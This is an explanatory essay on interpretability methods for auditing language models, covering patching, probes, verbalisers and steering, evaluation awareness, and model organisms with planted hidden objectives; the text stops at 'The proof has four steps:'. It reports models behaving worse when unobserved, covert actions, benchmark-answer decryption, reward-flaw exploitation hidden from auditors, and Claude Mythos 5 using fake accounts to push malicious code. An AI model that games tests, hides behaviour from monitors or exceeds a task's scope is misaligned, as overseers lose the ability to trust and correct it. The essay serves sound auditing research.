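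Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used Pearl's definitions to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find which parts of the model carried the effect of changing the word, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave one internal component the value it would have had for "man". Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network. Vig and colleagues note that researchers can run the same sentence with and without an intervention, while in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

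Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If two applications differ only in income, patching won't reveal the components that recognise a loan application, because they do the same thing in both runs. The result also applies only to the prompts tested, as with any experiment on inputs.

The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose a third model refuses only if X and M both indicate a low income. Inserting M's low-income value into a high-income run changes nothing, because X still indicates a high income, but inserting M's high-income value into a low-income run reverses the refusal. In this model, M's low-income value is necessary but not sufficient for refusal. A fourth model, which refuses if either X or M indicates a low income, gives the opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend choosing the direction to suit the question and warn that neither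 result implies the other.

Even the definition of an indirect effect depends on this choice. Pearl's formula inserts the new value of M into the original run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, instead start from the changed run and restore the old value, giving Y(x′) − Y(x′, M(x)). The two definitions agree for Models 1 and 2, but for the model that needs both signals, Pearl's indirect effect is 0 and theirs is 1. Pearl's direct effect is also 0 there, even though the total effect is 1, so the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. They roughly added up in GPT-2, which surprised Vig and colleagues.

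Real models contain something like the fourth model's "either" arrangement. When researchers disable one component, a backup that normally does little can compensate for it. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of the loss. An evaluator who disabled the main component would measure only about 30% of its normal contribution.

### Choosing the replacement value

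Many experiments set internal values to zero instead of copying them from another prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons (single internal values) to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on reworded questions and on new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like the part of the model that stores knowledge about capitals.

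But when Yavuz replaced the 12 values with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they could hardly have carried information specific to Paris. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from them, which zeroing removed. An evaluator who zeroes a supposed "low income" value and sees the refusals disappear should therefore also replace it with the value from another low-income application. If the value stands for low income, the decision should stay the same.

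### From one value to a whole algorithm

A patch tests one internal value, but an explanation usually describes several steps. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of internal values in the network, then makes the same change in both and checks whether the outputs agree.

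The change is an interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues also call an "activation patch". The system runs on one input, the base, with some variables fixed at the values they take for another input, the source. Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the two results.

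Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, and its answer is also "false". Copying only the first pair's result from source to base gives the algorithm "no match" for both pairs, which changes its answer to "true". If four neurons in the network hold the first pair's result, copying their values should also change the network's answer to "true". Just copying an answer from one run to the other couldn't produce this change, because both original answers were "false".

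Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed that it passed every such test. For other networks, they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Because scores can fall below 1, faithfulness becomes a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed.

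They also explain why behavioural methods can't support such claims. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if their internal structures differ. Its inventors present this as an advantage because the method works on any model, but it also means LIME can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2.

Having a network's weights does not make its algorithm obvious. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task instead of building it by hand, nothing in its weights showed whether it used the algorithm. In earlier work, the result for each pair was spread over many neurons, so Geiger's team learned a rotation of the internal values to find the match between the network and the algorithm.

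### What gradients add

Patching every component in a large model takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients. A single backward pass through the network, from output to input, gives the gradient (slope) of the output with respect to every internal value. Multiplying each gradient by the change a patch would make estimates that patch's effect. In the small example, the gradient of Y with respect to M is 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, so it distinguishes the two models without anyone setting M.

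The estimate uses the slope at the starting point for the whole change, so it can be badly wrong when the slope varies. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−4m)), where m is an internal value. The probability is 0.98 at m = 1 and 0.02 at m = −1, so a patch from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.96. But the slope at m = 1 is only 0.07, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives an estimated drop of 0.14, about one seventh of the true effect.

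*AtP* (2024) found this kind of error in attention, where flat regions caused gradient-based estimates to miss important components. These estimates can also be too large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they were about twice as large as the real effects on average, and the squared correlation between estimated and real effects was only 0.27.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by also measuring how fast the slope changes:

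effect ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is the slope, h is the rate at which the slope changes, and δ is the size of the patch. In the loan example, the second term adds a drop of 0.54, which brings the estimate to 0.69, much better but still short of 0.96. Dividing the second term by the first gives a warning score. A score near or above 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate, and here the score is 3.9. Zhang and Wang's method splits large patches into smaller steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% on a model with 8 billion parameters.

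Another option is to actually run some of the patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in the gradient estimates, so a few well-chosen patches can fix most of it. Gradients are therefore mainly a quick way to find candidates to patch among thousands of components, and the patches then provide the evidence.

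### The least access that each claim needs

| Claim | Loan example | Least access that can establish it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input matters | The stated income affects the decision | Output only | Change the income and repeat the runs |
| A concept matters | Wealth affects the decision, however the form expresses it | Output only | Rewrite every sign of wealth |
| The model holds some information | An internal value follows the income | Reading activations | Compare the value across applications |
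| An internal value carries the effect | That value pushes the answer towards refusal | Writing activations | Insert the low-income value into a high-income run |
| A step is necessary | The refusal depends on that value | Writing activations, or an API that accepts edited reasoning if the step is in the text | Replace the value in a low-income run |
| No other route exists | Income affects the decision only through that value | Writing activations for the tested applications; weights for all applications | Fix the value at each level in turn and change the income |

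Log-probabilities do not appear in the third column because they save runs but never make a new type of claim possible.

The last claim is the hardest to establish. In the model that refuses only if X and M both indicate a low income, an evaluator who fixes M at its high-income value will find that changing the income has no effect, so income appears to have no other route to the decision. Fixing M at its low-income value reveals the direct route, because changing the income then reverses the decision. Path patching, a more detailed version of the experiment, changes a value for only one of the components that receive it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for telling apart two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. A component may affect the output only through a second component, or it may affect the output directly while the second component strengthens or weakens the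 signal.

Refuting a claim can take less access than establishing it. The "part-time" test of a supposed internal value, for example, needs only text.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Defenders of API-only audits can reply that internal access doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

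They tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, an average of about 536 per circuit. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for a place in the network that matches it under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

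Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

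Some of these rivals exist because the circuit strategy reads activations without setting them. In one network, Méloux and colleagues list two possible labels, "A" and "A or B", for the same neuron with the same cut-off. Its input A is true unless both original inputs are 1, and its input B is true if both are 0. The labels differ only when B is true and A is false, and as with the deciding case in Models 1 and 2, this never occurs naturally. Setting the two earlier neurons separately would create this case and rule out one of the labels. But the other strategy used interventions and still found 159 matches, so intervening does not remove the problem entirely.

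Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria can't single out one explanation. They accept that this may not matter for predicting or controlling the network. But researchers who want to find the one true account need stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough, because it still left more than one candidate in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other.

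Agreement under intervention can be uninformative if researchers may match an algorithm to a network in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated matching can align any network with any algorithm. Researchers therefore have to restrict the matching in advance. Most allow only linear matchings, which assumes that models store information linearly.

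Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far from language models, but there is evidence of the same problem in language models. Yavuz tested three small language models on two-step riddles. One riddle about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", and solving it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle. Copying neuron values in this way made the models prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", on 28 of 32 riddles, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

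Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The patches show that these neurons can change the answer, but not that the model depends on these particular 12.

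Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits found with common words and rare words contained different connections. Yet the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method selects somewhat arbitrarily among redundant connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

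*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits. It examined the use of circuits as evidence and found that different defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results come from different experiments, so neither shows which result an auditor should expect for a new model.

The objection is strong against claims such as "the model runs this algorithm". It is much weaker against "setting this value reversed the decision on these 50 applications", which is an experimental result and stays true however many explanations fit it. Any explanation has to account for that result, and this rules out Model 2. An evaluator with only API access can't rule out Model 2, and also faces every ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. Auditors with internal access should therefore report their interventions and the results, and treat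 the algorithm they infer as one possible explanation.

### When only behaviour is at stake

If the two models always make the same decisions, neither the bank nor a regulator has much reason to care which one the bank uses. The difference matters once someone changes the model. Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. A manufacturer that wants to remove the side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work. For that it needs the drug's direct effect, because the total effect includes whatever the aspirin contributes.

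Suppose a developer wants its model to stop refusing poor applicants, and edits it so that M is always 0. Model 1 stops refusing them, but Model 2 behaves exactly as before. The developer could not have predicted which would happen by reading M, even over a thousand runs. A monitor that checks M for income-based refusals would also fail in Model 2 after this edit, because M would be 0 while the refusals continued.

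Ordinary further training can also make the models behave differently, even if it doesn't target M. Let M = cX and Y = aM + bX, where Y is now a refusal score. Model 1 has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, and Model 2 has a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. Both give a low-income applicant a score of 1. Suppose we train each model for one step on the same low-income application to lower the score, reducing each weight by 0.1 times its gradient.

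| | Gradients for a, b, c | New a, b, c | New refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Model 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.1, 0.9, 1 | 0.80 |

The models made identical decisions before training and received identical training, but now have different scores. In Model 2 the weight c doesn't change, because M had no influence on the output. In principle, fine-tuning through an API is therefore a crude way to intervene on a model's internals. But to infer Model 1 from a score of 0.71, an outsider would have to know how the weights combine, which the provider of a closed model does not reveal.

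A behavioural audit therefore applies only to the version the evaluator tested. After an update, the evaluator has to repeat the surname swaps, even if the old and new versions gave the same answers on every earlier test. The evaluator may not notice an unannounced update unless the model still returns the log-probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues' checks require.

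## What deeper access has shown about frontier models

A regulator who repeats the surname swaps after every update learns how the model treats surnames during tests. If the model recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better in it, the results may not apply to real applicants. Developers have studied evaluation awareness using access that ordinary API users don't have.

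Sometimes anyone reading the transcript could notice that a model had recognized it was being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while taking a benchmark of hard web searches, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

API users can also measure part of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a chance to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, but it is a sound use of output-only access because it measures the total effect of adding one sentence.

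Fable 5.2 may already have recognised the test in some of the runs without the added line, so the true figure when it doesn't suspect a test could be above 34%. An API user can easily give a model a reason to suspect a test but can't reliably remove that suspicion, which requires changing the model's reasoning or its activations.

### Editing the reasoning of o3

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI changed the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that the model hides) rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

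The edits seem to have started from different sets of runs, since their starting rates differ. Removal required runs where o3 had written about a test, and insertion presumably used runs where it had not. If so, the two sets differed by 11.3 percentage points before editing. Removing the reasoning closed nearly all of that gap, while inserting it closed about half.

On this reading, the written suspicion affected o3's behaviour, because deleting the text should have changed little if o3 had recognised the test internally and merely mentioned it. Inserting the suspicion may have had a weaker effect because the inserted sentences fitted badly with the rest of the reasoning, or because the runs where o3 raised the suspicion unprompted contained stronger signs of a test.

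Like Lanham and colleagues' tests, this experiment needs raw reasoning that the evaluator can edit, so customers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can't run it.

An auditor also cannot assume that a model always behaves better in a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini recognised that a scenario was artificial. When it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it took more unethical actions. In one case, it described blackmail in its reasoning as the "solution" to the puzzle. A model's real behaviour could therefore be better or worse than its test behaviour, depending on what kind of test it takes the situation to be.

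### Reading recognition that the model doesn't write down

Editing the reasoning can't reach a suspicion that the model never writes down. To look for one, researchers read the model's activations, and the simplest tool for this is a probe. They collect activations from prompts that mention a test and from matched prompts that don't, then subtract the second average from the first:

v = average(h | test) − average(h | no test)

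Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model. The probe's score for a new prompt is h·v, which is high if the activations lie in the direction of the test prompts. Suppose h has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 1) for the others. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 5, and the midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so the probe classifies the new prompt as a test. The 7 doesn't affect the score because the second number in v is 0.

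*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model. But a probe can respond to any difference between the two sets of prompts, such as how formal they are.

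An activation verbaliser needs no list of concepts in advance, because it describes an activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained theirs as follows:

1. They made two copies of the model under study, one to be the verbaliser and the other to be the reconstructor.
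2. They gave both copies some initial training on text summaries, because untrained copies produced nonsense.
3. They fed the verbaliser an activation in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and it wrote a short description.
4. The reconstructor received only the description and tried to reproduce the activation.
5. Further training rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to close reconstructions, and improved the reconstructor at the same time.

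The verbaliser and reconstructor together form a natural language autoencoder. Its score is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Using a verbaliser requires only read access to activations, but building one this way requires access to the model's weights.

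### What the percentages measure

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests), Anthropic applied a verbaliser to automated audits, which put the model through simulated conversations and tasks. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic used the verbaliser to read one position in each turn, just before the model's response. Of all turns, 83.0% showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed it in some form.

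Apollo Research breaks down the last figure as 6.5% unstated and 0.8% stated. The remaining 0.3% must be turns where the awareness appeared in both the activations and the text. The model therefore mentioned a test in about 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser detected the awareness in only about a quarter of those. Perhaps the model often recognised the test later, while writing. Whatever the reason, one reading per turn probably misses much of the awareness.

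Only a few per cent of turns contained unstated awareness, but 28.7% of separate conversations did. The verbaliser flagged seven of about 2,700 turns in a comparison set from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a darknet market and refused to buy highly enriched uranium. In its reasoning, the model discussed nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions included "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes". An API user could have confirmed the refusal and read the stated reason, but would have had no sign that the model might have refused because it suspected a test.

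Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the later figure of 16% for Claude Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, on a test of destructive actions during coding. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. For these figures, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned a test. If the readings were independent, a rate of 0.35% per reading would be enough to flag 16% of transcripts, so the contrast with real conversations is more informative than the 16% itself.

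### Whether to believe a verbaliser

A language model writes the descriptions, so they will sound plausible whether or not they are accurate. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true.

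They could check those claims against the prompt, but nobody has a record of what the model recognised internally. The verbaliser's output might also include conclusions that the activation doesn't represent. If an activation represents only "darknet market" and "uranium", the verbaliser could still produce "safety evaluation", because conversations like that usually are safety evaluations.

The researchers therefore tested whether the readings changed when they should. Readings of evaluation awareness were generally higher on tests than on real use. They rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. They also tended to fall when a language model rewrote test questions to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory, though several of these differences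 could have been noise. This is decent evidence that the readings track something about test recognition, but 16% is not an estimate of how often the model recognises a test. In a blackmail scenario, the verbaliser's readings showed less awareness than the model had openly stated.

Another experiment tested whether a state the verbaliser described affected the model's answer. Opus 4.6 received a formula that rewarded even numbers, then a user's request for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The verbaliser's descriptions included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each of the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd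 numbers more often, and random changes had less effect.

An ordinary hint test could in principle have shown that the formula mattered, but only the intervention showed that the activation at that token carried some of the formula's effect. The result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

Deeper access also helped explain behaviour unrelated to tests. Opus 4.6 had to run code to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, whereas the text alone could look like a deliberate attempt to hide the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote the number. A separate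 method, using gradients to trace influences through the network, also showed that the earlier answer had a greater effect on the output than the tool's result.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model replied. Anthropic then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An API user could have documented the odd replies but couldn't have searched the training data for their source.

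### Suppressing evaluation awareness

To find out whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour, researchers can suppress it and rerun the tests. They suppress it by steering, which requires write access to activations. They find a direction v in the same way as for a probe, then replace the activation h with h − αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength.

Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview with three directions, which represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. All three made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. With steering, the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6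 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Similar experiments on Opus 4.6 had also increased some misaligned behaviour.

Steering may change more than the target concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how the effect of steering varies with the concept, the prompt's wording and the layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which steering along a direction had the opposite effect on some inputs. It also found that steering can make a model misaligned, so an increase in bad behaviour under steering doesn't prove that the behaviour had been hidden.

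Anthropic also steered with unrelated directions as a control, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. These had smaller or no clear effects, so the increase didn't come just from disturbing the model. But these controls don't rule out the possibility that one direction represents two related concepts. Harmful requests and safety tests have a lot in common, so a direction for "this is a test" might also represent "this user is up to something". Suppressing that would make the model more cooperative with misuse even if evaluation awareness played no part. It would also fit the results, where misuse increased the most. A better control would be a direction for suspicious users in real conversations.

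Anthropic's experiments show how hard steering can be to interpret. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to use. Anthropic steered it along a direction associated with unsafe and risky code. Weakening this direction reduced the searching because the model no longer considered doing it. Strengthening the direction moderately also reduced the searching, but because the model refused the task. An auditor who looked only at the search rate would have missed that the two reductions had different causes.

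*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tests steering on a model that researchers had trained to write one style of code in tests and another in real use, so they knew its true behaviour. Steering made the model use its real-world style during a test. This shows the method can work, though a habit researchers trained into a model may be easier to switch off than one that developed by itself.

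### The newest models

Anthropic has since changed how it measures evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

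| Model | Figure | Share of what | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6.5% | Turns in automated audits | Verbaliser at one position, unstated awareness only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | Transcripts of a coding safety test | Verbaliser at 50 positions, any one enough |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Transcripts of automated audits | Investigator and judge, score of 6 or more |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Transcripts of automated audits | Investigator and judge, score of 6 or more |

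The rise from 6.5% to 43% therefore doesn't measure growth in evaluation awareness. The last two rows are comparable, and they show a real but much smaller increase.

The new score also includes a causal claim, because a judge infers from readings that the awareness shaped a choice. As with Model 2's internal value, a reading can match a choice without causing it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. peralice's drop from 34% to 7% is closer to such an estimate, but it covers one task on Fable 5.2, and peralice could only change the prompt.

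Part of the published evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming, which includes reasoning about how the model's work will be graded. OpenAI adds that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort. Forkast also describes the model's internal reasoning as more opaque than before. If so, checks that depend on written reasoning will miss more, and activations will matter more.

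Nearly all the evidence from activations comes from Anthropic, which chose the scenarios, ran the tools and decided what to publish. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related problem that the evaluators are largely models from the same family as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained verbalisers for several open models. Outsiders can use these to check the method, but not the results for Claude.

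Such results matter to a dispute from October 2026 between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models recognised the tests. Repeating the same tests can't settle the question, because both explanations predict good behaviour. Repeating them with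 the newer models' evaluation awareness suppressed could help to distinguish the explanations, provided that the steering doesn't change the rest of the models' behaviour.

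## Audits of models with known hidden behaviours, with and without internal access

Nobody can look up why Anthropic's newer models behaved better in those hacking tests, and any audit of a real model has the same problem. If the auditor finds nothing, either the model has no hidden behaviour or the method missed it. Researchers get around this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. An auditor who hasn't been told the behaviour tries to find it, and the researchers score the answer. They can also measure how much access helps by giving some auditors more of it than others.

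### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. They wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for needless decimal places, and trained the model to cater to them and hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. The exercise is therefore better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of activations or weights, and API customers normally get none of the three.

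People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents replaying the game in July 2025. A single agent won only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be too high.

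Two text-only methods had worked to some extent on the original model. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and it produced information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples. The other has the model complete an unfinished text about "the assistant". It produced such information in 11.4% of samples, which gives twenty samples about a 91% chance of containing at least one clue. But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same objective with somewhat different training, and both methods almost never worked on it. An outsider who gets no clues can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or has had this kind of training.

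The replication also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. One feature was active where the model exploited the flaws, for example on needless decimals and film recommendations. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they did not run a game to test whether an auditor would have understood the feature.

### Models that explain themselves truly, falsely or not at all

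An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour with an internal tool might have found it just as easily by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They controlled for it by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to answer yes or no according to planted rules. The questions were whether to buy a car, watch a film, or report that a request to an AI system broke its policy. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a model might report a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

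They trained a third of the models to explain their answers with the real rule, a third to cite fields that played no part in it, and a third to give only the answer. The audit then had four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus at most one kind of extra information.
2. It wrote down the rule that the model seemed to follow.
3. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 other inputs.
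4. The researchers counted how many of the model's answers it had predicted correctly.

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own words | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
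| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

The researchers started the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" to get its own words, so this method requires prefilling. Relevance patching, the best of the gradient methods, estimates how much each field contributed to the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". The logit lens turns an intermediate state of the model into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped computing there.

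The model's own explanations raised the auditor's score by 8.8 points when they were true and lowered it by 1.9 points when they were false. The drop was probably small because the auditor could also compare the explanations with ten real answers. Relevance patching helped in all three cases, and it did roughly as well as true explanations, given that each score is uncertain by about two points. Its advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know whether the model's explanations are true, which nobody knows in advance about a real model.

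A simple program that used only the ten answers scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, nearly the same as relevance patching. It sampled many decision trees that fitted the answers and took a majority vote. Its advantage was that its design relied on every rule being a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. In this test, a good assumption about the form of the rule helped about as much as access to gradients.

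Relevance patching was more useful for identifying which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored this with a measure that penalises both missing and wrong fields. On the models without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, the score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, while prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The auditor often identified the right fields without working out the exact thresholds. Identifying the fields would largely be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether surnames affect loan decisions.

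The design also disadvantaged text-only auditors, because they could not choose their inputs. Someone with an ordinary API could change one field at a time and see which changes reversed the decision. More queries can also make up for a lack of internal access. With three examples, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than the examples-only method on the models with false or no explanations, but the gap narrowed with more examples.

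Most of the internal tools failed because they measured what the model represents, which can include fields, such as a car's colour, that the decision may not depend on. For the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 46.8% of the variation in scores, and whether the field belonged to the rule explained only another 2.3%. For relevance patching, these figures were 3.4% and 55.5%.

### A limit on what internal access can add

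Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can improve such predictions:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here D is the record of inputs and answers, V is the model's explanation, and W is the output of the internal tool. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows X and whatever is in the brackets. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

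The proof has four steps:

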